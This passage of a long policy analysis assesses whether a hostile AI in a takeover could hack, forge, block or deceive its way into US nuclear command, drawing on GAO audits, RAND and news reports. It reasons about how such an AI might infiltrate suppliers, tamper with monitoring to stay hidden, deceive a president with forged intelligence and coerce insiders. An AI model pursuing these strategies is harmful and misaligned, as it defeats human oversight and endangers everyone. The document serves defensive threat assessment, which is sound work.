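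Even so, the board expected nuclear deterrence to remain viable. It reasoned that only a few states, all with a great deal to lose, could carry out a top-tier operation, and that the United States could identify who was behind any attack large enough to threaten the country. That argument is reasonable for China or Russia, but it offers very little reassurance about a hostile AI, which might not care what the United States could destroy in return.

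The board returned to the subject in 2017. According to Federal News Network, James Miller, a co-chair of the new task force, told senators that key American strike systems, including nuclear ones, had to function "even after the most advanced cyber attack", and that this was "not a simple task". The task force also advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default", which suggests that its members expected designers to connect them unless someone objected.

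The most detailed published test results are in a 2018 GAO report, which reviewed cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on major weapon systems under development. Nearly all of the systems had flaws that could have ruined a mission, and testers found them mostly with simple tools. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team worked unnoticed for several weeks. One system's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. Operators of another system mistook the testers' attack for one of its usual crashes. One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

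These results are alarming, but it is hard to say how far they apply to nuclear command. GAO did not name the systems, and their makers had a chance to repair them before they entered service. One system kept out remote users and failed only against insiders and people with physical access. Such a system would offer some protection against an AI, which would have only remote access unless it could recruit someone. But the tests were short and did not imitate the most capable attackers, so GAO thought they had probably found only a fraction of the flaws.

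GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) also examined the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads. It found gaps in how the agency and its contractors followed six basic practices for managing cyber risk. Three of the seven main contractors did not believe that their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. A small subcontractor would be an obvious first target for an AI that already held commercial networks. The agency has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations, largely by issuing new directives and plans. These clarify responsibilities but do not establish that any particular subcontractor is secure.

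A follow-up, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), reports that officials had reviewed some older warhead designs and concluded that they contain little digital technology at risk. Designs due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. The National Nuclear Security Administration had no inventory of the digital technology in its weapons, and it thought its factories and laboratories might have hundreds of thousands of computer-controlled systems, from fire suppression to 3D printers. Sabotage at a factory could plausibly stop a weapon from working, but it would not help anyone forge a presidential order.

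There is much less public evidence about NC3 itself. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026) should eventually provide the most direct evidence, since it is meant to assess what the Pentagon has done about cyber risks in high-risk NC3 systems. The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, announced the audit in January, but no findings were public by early December. The same office's previous study of a related question, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), is entirely classified.

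The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) gives some idea of everyday practice at sites that the military considers critical, though it is not about NC3 in particular. According to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Says Air Force Improved Cybersecurity at Critical Sites*, all five bases in the audit lacked staff with enough cyber expertise, and most people in charge of control systems never heard about flaws that they could have fixed. Both problems would help a skilled attacker.

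### What AI could do by 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI could assist with most steps of a cyberattack but still could not reliably carry out a long one alone. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors, but these findings were out of date within the year.

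Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found flaws in code that the world's main operating systems and browsers depend on. One flaw was 27 years old, and some of the flawed code had passed millions of automated tests. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, ranks the model near the best human experts at finding flaws and working out how to exploit them. Mythos also completed a simulated network attack that would have taken a person ten hours.

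The consultancy Booz Allen later tested models against a real network. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a leading model that carried out every stage of an attack without help. The firm found meaningful hacking ability in both American and Chinese models. Criminals are also using such tools. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used commercial AI services to break into devices protected only by weak passwords.

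None of this was a test against NC3, which is very different from the systems that were tested. The oldest flaws Mythos found were in open-source code, which it could read in full and run any number of times. Nuclear command software is secret, and some of it runs on machines that nobody has written new programs for in decades. An intruder in a company's network also gets immediate responses to its commands, which an air-gapped network doesn't allow.

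Even so, the results may apply to military systems. GAO's 2018 report noted that many weapon systems contain commercial and open-source software, so they may share flaws found in common code. The Defense Science Board classed attackers who could find new flaws as middle-tier, and a model can now do this cheaply. Top-tier attackers could also plant flaws by getting into the supply chain, which used to take billions of dollars and years of effort. In the scenario, the AI already runs many of the suppliers' computers, so it would be reasonable to treat it as a top-tier attacker, though it might have had much less time than a state to prepare.

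### Three obstacles, and whether they would stop an AI

In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said he considered hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. He named three obstacles: nuclear networks are heavily defended, an intruder who stays inside risks detection, and attackers can't rehearse on the real target.

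They had in mind a state planning a first strike. Such a state has to disable almost everything at once, because a single surviving submarine could destroy its cities. A hostile AI, by contrast, may already be running the systems of the companies that supply nuclear command, and it may not fear retaliation.

Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to defend NC3 with several redundant networks, different software in each, and AI defences of their own. This is a strong protection against another state. If the software came from five companies, for example, the attacker would need five separate break-ins. The protection is weaker against an AI that runs all five companies' computers, because it could tamper with every product, and planners could no longer count on the networks failing separately.

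However, a hostile AI that took control of a supplier would not automatically control the equipment already delivered. A radio that a crew installed in 2019 contains nothing that an AI wrote in 2027, unless someone has updated it since. Military updates are also slow. Officials in one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that testing one fully could take months. This delay is usually a weakness because known flaws stay open for longer, but if a hostile AI controlled the supplier's computers, it would also give testers time to notice something wrong with an update.

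An open takeover would also put crews on their guard, since no sensible commander would install anything from contractors whose networks an AI was known to hold. The AI could use the supply chain only while it remained hidden, so how long it had been inside suppliers before anyone noticed would matter more than how many networks it eventually held. After years there, it could plausibly have corrupted some nuclear systems. If it targeted those systems only after openly seizing civilian networks, it would probably be too late to reach them through suppliers.

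The second obstacle is the difficulty of staying hidden for years. If defenders had a 3 percent chance each month of noticing an intrusion (an invented figure), an intruder in one system would have about a one in three chance of staying hidden for three years. If it were in ten systems, and the chances of detection were independent, it would have almost no chance of keeping all ten intrusions hidden that long. Finding one would also lead defenders to search for the others. The AI's odds would be much better if defenders relied on monitoring software that it had altered, because their chance of noticing might then be close to zero.

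A state that is detected also risks retaliation, since a rival might take a cyberattack on its nuclear command as the start of a war. This risk might not deter an AI with no population to protect and with copies in many countries. It would work better on an AI that still needed people to run its power stations. A state usually survives being caught spying on a nuclear network, but an AI caught before it had secured its position might be shut down. Detection would therefore be very dangerous for an AI in hiding and much less dangerous for one that had already taken over.

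Discovery could also be dangerous for humans. If American operators found hostile code in their nuclear network, they would probably suspect Russia or China before suspecting an AI. The Defense Science Board was confident that investigators could trace the largest attacks, partly because it assumed they would have enough time, but it did not consider an attacker that controlled many of the networks where they would look for clues.

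The third obstacle, the difficulty of rehearsing an attack, seems the most robust. Winter-Levy explains that an attacker cannot try its code on the actual networks, because that might look like the beginning of a first strike. It has to build a virtual or physical copy, which can be only as accurate as its knowledge of the highly secret networks. Attackers can rehearse easily against ordinary targets. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which attackers had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products in a private laboratory. They could do this because anyone can buy security products, unlike American missile launch centres.

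An AI inside the suppliers' networks would know more about nuclear systems than most states do. It might find designs, source code and records of past faults, and it could run many simulations at once. In 2013 the Defense Science Board described "staggering losses" of design information from the Pentagon and its contractors. But the most sensitive documents are on classified networks, which the AI would have to enter first, and some of the oldest equipment may have no complete digital record. Even perfect drawings would omit local changes, improvised repairs and crews' habits, any of which could cause a plan that worked in simulation to fail.

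It is less clear how certain of success an AI would need to be before it attacked. A state would be mad to attempt a disarming first strike with a 70 percent chance of success, but an AI that expected humans to attack its data centres anyway might accept those odds, because doing nothing would be worse. Being unable to rehearse makes an attack on nuclear command less likely to work, but it may not stop an AI in that position from trying.

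### Defending with AI and disconnecting

Defenders would also have AI, and it is unclear whether AI helps them more than it helps attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole subject. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time and skill an attack requires, but could favour defenders later if they invest in it.

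Defenders of nuclear command systems should have some advantages. The systems' owners have the source code, or can demand it, and can search it for flaws in private before anyone else sees it. Defense One (2026) reported in May 2026 that the government was interested in using tools like Mythos to find and patch flaws before adversaries gain the same ability. The National Security Agency, which protects classified American systems, had access to Mythos that spring, but the agency that protects civilian infrastructure did not, according to Axios (2026). The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that AI can help overstretched security teams detect and respond to intrusions.

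In the ChinaTalk interview, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, describes cyber conflict as a race between attackers exploiting a flaw and defenders finding it, fixing it and distributing the fix. AI speeds up finding flaws far more than distributing fixes, at least where a technician has to visit each site and a faulty repair could disable a missile. GAO reports that defenders' AI tools are hard to test. A defensive model that runs in a commercial data centre would be useless once the hostile AI controlled the data centre, so the military would need its own copy on its own machines.

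Defenders could also take the simpler step of pulling the cables that link a command post to outside networks. This would cut an intruder off from any code it had left inside and stop it from sending more. A state at war might hesitate to do this, but in an AI takeover the outside networks would be of little use anyway, so defenders would lose less by disconnecting.

Disconnecting a network does not remove code that is already inside and needs no further instructions, as Stuxnet demonstrated. Disconnection also cannot be complete, because crews still have to receive orders by radio or some other link. Commanders can at most reduce the number of openings and watch the ones that remain.

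Preparation makes it much easier to keep a hostile AI out of nuclear networks. The Defense Science Board recommended in 2013 that the Pentagon set aside a small part of its conventional forces and keep it permanently separate from the rest, such as 20 aircraft, chosen by tail number, from a fleet of hundreds. The board thought the Pentagon could afford to protect a few military systems against the best attackers, but not all of them. The same reasoning could apply to nuclear command. A few transmitters and command posts that had never accepted an update from a connected supplier would give an AI far less to exploit than a whole network that operators disconnected on the day of the crisis.

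Whether anyone would have such a reserve ready depends on how fast they adapt to advances in AI. Winter-Levy argues that the danger is greatest when AI advances faster than states can adapt, which opens "windows of vulnerability". Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in widely used code in 2026, while new warheads and satellites take a decade or more to build. If the Pentagon repairs its nuclear systems as slowly as it usually buys them, such a window could stay open for years.

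## Whether an AI could issue or forge a launch order

A hostile AI that had broken into a nuclear network would still have to get people to obey it. American missile and submarine crews launch only after using secret codes to check that the order comes from the proper authority. The AI would have to send a message that passed those checks, or influence someone who could give a genuine order.

### From the president to the missile

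*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how a US nuclear launch would work, based on public documents and interviews with former officials. If sensors indicate an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with advisers, who explain the threat and the options. If they begin to discuss a nuclear strike, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a more formal decision conference.

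The only safeguard at this stage is the people on the call, and they have limited power to stop an order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president needs no one's agreement to order a launch and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

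The president chooses from a book of prepared plans, or asks Strategic Command for a new plan if there is time. A military aide carries the book in a 40-pound briefcase called the "football", which also holds secure communications equipment. The briefcase is a physical safeguard because an AI could not take it from the aide over a network.

Presidents need a plastic card known as the "biscuit" to prove their identity to the command centre. The card reportedly bears a printed random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates each day. People often call this "the nuclear codes", but it only shows that the person giving the order is the president, and it cannot unlock or fire a weapon.

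Staff at the command centre then turn the order into an emergency action message. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is only about 150 characters long. It reportedly contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The staff could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision. The message is protected by computed codes and the people trusted to use them.

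When the message arrives, each crew opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card and compares its codes with those in the message. In a control centre for Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the force, the safe has two locks and each of the two officers can open only one. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn the keys at the same moment in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The locks and keys enforce the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. On a submarine, four people reportedly must take part.

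As a further check, launching the land-based missiles takes at least two crews. Five crews share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Two crews can launch even if the other three refuse.

The last safeguard on most American weapons is a physical coded lock called a permissive action link. Hays writes that its designers meant it to slow the process so that a human could make a final check. Even so, a land-based missile could leave its silo two minutes after the crew receives the order, and a submarine could be ready to fire in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

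### Why control of the channel does not confer authority

An AI that controlled a military radio link could block, delay or misdirect a launch order. It could also transmit messages of its own, but a crew would reject any that lacked the right codes.

Suppose the sealed card carries a random code of eight characters, each a letter or a digit. This format is invented for illustration. With 36 possibilities for each character, there are 36^8 possible codes, or about 2.8 trillion, so an AI that guesses once has about one chance in 2.8 trillion of being right. A million different guesses would improve its chances only to about one in 2.8 million, and the crew would have reported the bad messages long before then.

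The AI's speed would hardly help. A computer making a billion guesses a second could run through every possible code in 47 minutes, but in this example it could test a guess only by sending it to a crew with a card. If the crew took 30 seconds over each message, checking every code would take about 2.7 million years. Mathematical skill would not help either, because a random code has no pattern to find. A code that a machine calculates from a secret number is easier to forge, since anyone who learned the number and the method could make valid codes.

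An AI that controlled the channel might be able to tamper with a genuine order. If the code were only attached to the message, the AI could leave it in place and change the target. Cryptographers prevent this by calculating the code from both the message and a secret, so that changing even one character makes the code wrong. They can also make each code valid only once, so that an intruder can't record an order and reuse it. Hays describes the real messages as highly encrypted and the sealed codes as time-sensitive, which suggests protection of this kind, but the exact method is secret.

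### The people and machines that handle the codes

The odds of 2.8 trillion to one apply only if the AI doesn't already know the code. A machine generates the codes, and people print them, deliver them and lock them away. If someone had tampered with the machine so that it could produce only 10,000 different codes, a single guess would succeed one time in 10,000, even though the codes still looked random.

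To do this, the AI would have to get into one of the most closely guarded agencies in the United States, and controlling the civilian internet would not be enough. The AI would also have to get in before the code was on a sealed card in a safe, because no network connects to the card. An AI that took over the agency's computers a day later could not change the code on the card, but it might find a copy on those computers if anyone had kept one.

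The command centre may be more sensitive than the president's card, which gets most of the public attention. The card only identifies the president to the staff, who then add the codes that the crews check. According to the public account, someone who stole the card would still have to persuade the staff to act, whereas someone who controlled the centre's codes might be able to send a valid order without the president. The safeguards against this are largely procedural. The two-person rule applies here too, and Hays also describes split knowledge, in which no one person knows enough to complete a critical step alone.

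These rules work well against one bad or frightened insider, because an officer blackmailed by an AI would still need a colleague's help. They work less well when the same forged message deceives both officers. Both compare it with the same card, so if the codes are right, both will usually conclude that the order is genuine. The five-crew vote has the same limitation, because a forgery with the correct codes would pass in every control centre that received it.

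An AI might try to persuade an insider to help it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a superintelligent AI confined to a box. He tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him, and often succeeded. Because a human played the AI, the result has some relevance to an AI with only human-level abilities. But it was a game, and the gatekeepers had agreed to a conversation. Missile crews receive a short coded message and don't converse with its sender, so an AI would have no chance to persuade them. It would have a better chance with people it could contact for weeks over ordinary phones, such as someone who looks after codes or delivers them.

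Coded locks add protection against insiders who already have the weapon. In the talk *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) lists whom the locks should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, allies, and "rogue (or pressured)" American troops. Allies were the original reason, because the United States had stationed nuclear weapons on their territory. Pressured troops are the most relevant group for a hostile AI. A crew that doesn't know the code cannot arm the weapon, even if an AI threatens their families. Bellovin also quotes a weapons designer who suggested that bypassing the lock would be extremely difficult.

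But Knight-Boyle reports that the unlocking codes travel in the same message as the authentication codes. The lock is therefore an independent safeguard only if different people or machines hold the two sets of codes until the order goes out.

### Cloned voices

AI can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording. In 2024 the engineering company Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier email, but seeing and hearing what seemed to be colleagues removed the doubt.

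A fake president might fool people on a conference call, but would fail when the command centre asked for the code on the president's card. The code is random, so even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would not help an AI work it out. The code would also let a real president prove who was speaking if officers had heard so many fakes that they no longer trusted any voice.

An impostor would also have to answer questions. Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that a president who called without warning to order a strike would first face questions about what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. The command centre would probably bring in other senior officials, some of whom know the president well. It would have time to do this if no attack seemed to be under way. During an apparent missile attack, the president might have less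 than ten minutes to decide, and everyone would feel pressure to ask fewer questions. An AI would therefore have a better chance of passing off a fake order if it created a crisis first.

Public accounts give much more detail on how presidents prove their identity to officers than on how officers prove theirs to the president. Some people with experience of the system told Knight-Boyle or earlier researchers that the first warning could be as informal as a call to the president's mobile phone. Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, instead describe a formal process in which the White House Military Office finds the president and connects the president to a secure channel. An AI could call a mobile phone using a general's cloned voice, but to join the secure conference it would have to get into the encrypted voice system or the room where a real participant was sitting.

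### A deceived president

An AI that deceived the president, as in the earlier example of false warning displays, could prompt a valid launch order without breaking any codes. The order would pass every check because authentication establishes who gave it, not whether the reasons for it are true.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), led by Vermeer, lists three ways AI might bring about nuclear use: such deception, a government deliberately putting AI into the decision chain, and an AI taking unauthorised control of that chain. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) summarises the deception as potentially "soft", such as messages about an enemy that gradually convince leaders that a strike is necessary, or "hard", meaning manipulated signals or technical data.

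Hard deception depends mostly on whether leaders can trust their warning systems, which is a separate problem. Soft deception requires no access to military equipment. In the scenario, the president knows that something has seized the world's networks but may not know what. Over several weeks, forged documents and planted news reports could build a case that China was running the attack. The president might then order a strike on China, which the American command system would carry out as designed.

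AI Frontiers similarly argues that in ordinary crises the danger lies in people deciding to go to war, and that AI may already be increasing this danger through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable thought that using AI to advise decision-makers could be extremely risky. One panellist valued the slowness of diplomacy through human channels because it gives both sides time to step back. The president has ten minutes to decide, which leaves little time to find out that a convincing report is false.

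The remaining protection is other people's judgement, which they have sometimes exercised outside the official procedure. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to come to him or to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. An instruction like this could stop a launch ordered by a deceived president. It could also help an AI block a launch if the AI convinced officials that a sane president had lost touch with reality.

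### When the lock keeps out its owner

Preventing a launch would be much easier for an AI than forging an order. In the eight-character example, a forger would need the one right code out of about 2.8 trillion, but changing the code in a genuine order to any of the others would make a crew reject the order.

Changing a single message might do little harm if other copies got through intact. A mismatch between the command centre's codes and the crews' cards would be far worse, because the order would be invalid on every link, including backup radios and satellites. As with forgery, the sealed cards offer some protection, since an AI cannot rewrite them remotely. It would have to corrupt the codes before anyone printed the cards, or corrupt the command centre's copy afterwards. If that copy were also on paper, the AI could not alter it remotely either.

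Presidents have lost the cards that hold their codes even without an adversary's interference. After the attempt to assassinate Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent one to the dry cleaner's in a suit. While a card was missing, the president might not have been able to prove that an order came from him. There must be some procedure for replacing a card, and it has to be strict, because an impostor could use a lax one to get a card.

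If the National Security Agency's machine produces a new code every day, the president may depend during a long takeover on regular deliveries from an agency whose computers the AI is attacking. Staff could agree in advance to keep using the last trusted card, but public accounts do not reveal whether such an arrangement exists or how long an old card remains valid.

A military that fears being locked out of its own weapons has a reason to weaken the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, popularized the story that for years the Air Force set the launch code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that no one would be delayed by not knowing it. The Air Force has denied this. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that Blair's account confuses permissive action links with other systems that control a weapon's use. If the story is true, the code offered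 no protection, because the 100 million possible values of an eight-digit code provide security only if someone chooses among them at random.

### What RAND concluded about extinction

The RAND study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. It also found that to cause extinction by any means, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, access to key physical systems, the ability to keep going without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection.

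This finding concerns extinction, a much narrower question than whether an AI could launch a weapon. Vermeer explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Because this argument would hold even if every code and lock failed, it is very weak evidence that they would work.

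The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), arguing that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. By this reasoning, an AI would only need to show enough strength to end resistance, and could then cause extinction slowly, by any means it chose. The group adds that RAND considers two of the three nuclear routes in its report, deception and unauthorised control, to be serious risks, and that its only reason for not calling them existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

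One commenter on the reply defended RAND, noting that it had deliberately chosen to study extinction and had not tried to reassure anyone about nuclear war. That is fair, but the critics are right that studying only extinction leaves out most of what matters in a takeover. An AI that could fire one squadron's 50 missiles, or convince governments that it could, would have enormous power to coerce them without threatening the whole species.

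The Rotterdam comparison is also incomplete, because Germany already had the bombers. An AI would first have to get control of a weapon, and the critics do not show how it would get past the codes. Of the two routes they single out, deceiving a president would be much easier than taking unauthorised control. Deception would require only a believable lie and a crisis in which nobody had time to check it, whereas unauthorised control would require secrets kept on paper in safes or inside a few heavily protected organisations.

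## Whether orders would get through if an AI cut the links

An AI would need no codes to stop a nuclear order, because it would only have to keep the message from arriving. But while a forger can succeed with one false message on one link, an AI blocking an order would have to cut every link that might carry it and keep them all cut for as long as leaders kept sending.

An order might still get through if an AI only slowed military communications, because the message is short. An emergency action message has about 150 characters, or roughly 1,200 bits, so a radio link carrying only 50 bits a second could deliver it in 24 seconds.

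If the AI controlled only telephone companies and commercial satellites, it could shut off any links the military rents from them. If it had also broken into military ground stations, it could shut down links the military owns. It could try to jam any remaining radio links, but it would need powerful transmitters in the right places.

### Cables to the missile fields

Buried cables connect the underground launch control centres to the missile silos. Adkins's *ICBM Command and Control* gives their total length as 32,443 miles. Each squadron has its own network of five control centres and 50 silos, in which any centre can command any silo. Every point on the network repeats the commands it receives, so a command can take another route if a cable is broken. The Air Force has encrypted the commands since the 1970s.

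The Air Force maintains the cables itself. Willis's *Not your average cable company* describes a small unit at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana that looks after 2,100 miles of cable and monitors the air pressure inside it, which falls if something cuts the casing. An AI that controlled every American telephone company would not control these cables, and radio jamming would hardly affect them. To disrupt the links, it would need code inside the control centres' own equipment, or people willing to dig up the cables.

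But the cables cover only the last few miles. An order first has to reach the control centres from Washington, Omaha or an aircraft, and the centres can receive it by radio as well as by landline. Air Force Materiel Command describes an upgrade that gave each centre two kinds of receiver. One works at extremely high frequency, through satellites, with an antenna inside a 40,000-pound steel shelter. The other works at very low frequency, with a buried antenna that an officer on the project said could survive a direct nuclear strike. The same officer explains in the U.S. Air Force's *Product center finishes 250 million comm program* that a nuclear attack could disrupt radio, telephone, internet and satellite communications. An AI takeover could disrupt many of the same services, so the upgrade would also help against an AI.

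### Satellites and long-range radio

Orders sent by satellite go through the military's protected AEHF satellites. An AI that controlled only commercial satellites could not switch these off, but it might be able to if it got into the ground stations that control the AEHF satellites.

Jamming military links would be difficult. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* lists frequency hopping among their protections. The transmitter and receiver keep changing channel together, in a pattern that outsiders don't know. If there were 1,000 channels (an invented number), a jammer would have to guess the right one each time or spread its power across all of them, leaving a thousandth on each.

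High-frequency radio, also called shortwave, needs no satellites. Its signals bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and can cross an ocean. Nuclear explosions can disrupt them by disturbing the ionosphere for hours. Shortwave is also easier to jam than the AEHF satellites, although operators can change frequency and a powerful jammer reveals its position. The ground stations may be a greater weakness. If an order travels to a transmitter over a telephone company's line, an AI that controlled the company's network could stop it before it was broadcast.

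Submarines depend heavily on very low frequency radio because it penetrates a short way into seawater, while most other radio does not. A submerged submarine can receive these signals on a trailing antenna. Hays notes that submarines can also use two satellite bands, but only with an antenna at or above the surface.

Very low frequency radio is slow but dependable. Hackaday's *Radio apocalypse survivable low frequency communication system* (2025) describes an older Air Force network that was meant to carry launch orders to missile crews on these and slightly higher frequencies after a first nuclear exchange had wrecked the ionosphere. An efficient transmitter needs an enormous antenna, so few exist, and an AI could not easily build a jammer strong enough to cover an ocean. It would do better to attack the power supplies or control lines of the navy's few shore transmitters.

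### Aircraft as relays

The E-6B aircraft can stand in for a shore transmitter by sending very-low-frequency signals to submarines from a wire several miles long that trails behind it. According to Hays, both the E-6B and the E-4B, the president's flying command post, can also use shortwave, satellites and direct radio to ground posts, missile fields and other aircraft. Without satellites, they would lose their best-protected long-distance link but could still use shortwave, or fly close enough to the forces to reach them directly. To jam a direct link, an AI would need a transmitter near the aircraft or the receiver.

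The E-6B can also launch land-based missiles through the Airborne Launch Control System. According to AFCEA's *Modernizing the Airborne Nuclear Launch System*, a silo that loses contact with its control centre starts listening by radio for commands from the aircraft. The crew receives the order, authenticates it and transmits the launch command to an antenna buried at the silo. Colonel Eric Felt, who led the Air Force division responsible, said the system means an enemy would have to destroy 450 silos instead of 45 control centres. An AI would gain little by disabling the control centres if the aircraft were flying and its crew had a valid order.

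Cortino and Murphy describe a U.S. Cold War missile that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and would have broadcast launch orders after other links failed. The Air Force retired it in 1991. The Congressional Research Service reports that the E-6B, the aircraft that carries the airborne launch system, will fly until fiscal 2038, but that its successor, the E-130J, will only relay orders to submarines. In December 2025 the Air Force was still looking for companies to build a separate replacement for the E-6B's other duties.

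### Fifty missiles out of contact, 2010

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the land-based force, for about 45 minutes. The crews' consoles showed error messages and listed silos as down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). Security forces then spent several hours inspecting every silo in case someone had broken in.

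Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, reports that the silos and control centres on a squadron's network take turns to transmit, and that one control centre had begun transmitting in the wrong time slot. Investigators later traced the fault to one replacement circuit card. The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* explains that the card was an eighth of an inch short of fully inserted, which effectively jammed communications between the missiles and all five control centres.

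The five centres were supposed to back one another up, but a single card disrupted them all. The network is well protected against a broken cable because commands can take another route, but extra routes do not help much when a member of the network fills them with noise. The same type of part had failed at two other missile bases in the late 1990s, according to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010). Investigators of a 1998 failure had made recommendations that the Air Force never fully carried out, including laying a straightedge across the cards to check that they were level.

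The incident is much weaker evidence about what an outsider could do. Officials found no sign of hacking or sabotage, the other 400 land-based missiles were unaffected, and no one tried to send a launch order. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force said there was no outright outage and that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". Officials said an aircraft could have launched the missiles if necessary. That is plausible, but the incident did not test it. The Air Force did not activate the backup that day because the country was not on high alert.

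### Viasat's modems, 2022

The second case was a deliberate attack. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems lost their connection to KA-SAT, a commercial satellite that provides internet access in Europe. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), by Viasat, the satellite's owner, intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the network that operators used to manage customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect.

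The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack on Viasat's network to Russian military intelligence and says Ukraine lost military communications at the start of the war. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications". The attack also cut remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which were presumably not its target.

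Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the satellite. They could disrupt service without doing so, because a satellite link also depends on the equipment at each end and on the network that manages it. In this scenario, the AI would already be running such management networks at commercial operators, so it would not have to break in.

The attack affected only one section of the network, which served mainly consumers, and Viasat says that the government customers it managed directly kept their service. Ukraine's forces kept fighting, using other links. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. An AI that controlled the company, its suppliers and its delivery firms could prevent that kind of recovery. But the case is weak evidence about AEHF, because AEHF's terminals are not consumer modems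 and its managers work for the military.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

In both cases, many pieces of equipment failed together because they shared a network. In 2010 it was a squadron's cable network, and in 2022 it was a management network. A simple calculation shows how much such common-cause failures matter.

Suppose that five links can each carry an order, and that an AI has an 80 percent chance of cutting each one. If the links are independent, the chance that it cuts all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At least one link therefore survives, and the order gets through, about 67 percent of the time.

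If there is also a 50 percent chance that the AI can disable all five links at once through a shared weakness, the order's chance of getting through halves, from 67 percent to about 34 percent.

Making the links more independent would help more than adding links. Ten links with the same 50 percent chance of a shared weakness would deliver the order 45 percent of the time, and no number of links could raise that figure above 50 percent. If the chance of a shared weakness fell to 25 percent, the original five links would deliver the order about 50 percent of the time. Even two links with nothing in common would deliver it 36 percent of the time, slightly more often than five links with a 50 percent chance of a shared weakness.

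The percentages are invented, and even governments may not know the real ones, because a shared weakness is easy to overlook until something fails.

Adkins describes an older Minuteman design, installed at Grand Forks in North Dakota and in one squadron at Malmstrom, that achieved independence differently from the network at F.E. Warren. Its cables had no alternative routes, but a separate medium-frequency radio could do nearly everything the cables did. If the radio was down, this network would have been more vulnerable to a broken cable than the one at F.E. Warren. It might have been less vulnerable to a fault like the one in 2010, provided the fault stayed in the cable system.

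### Late orders, missing orders and silent crews

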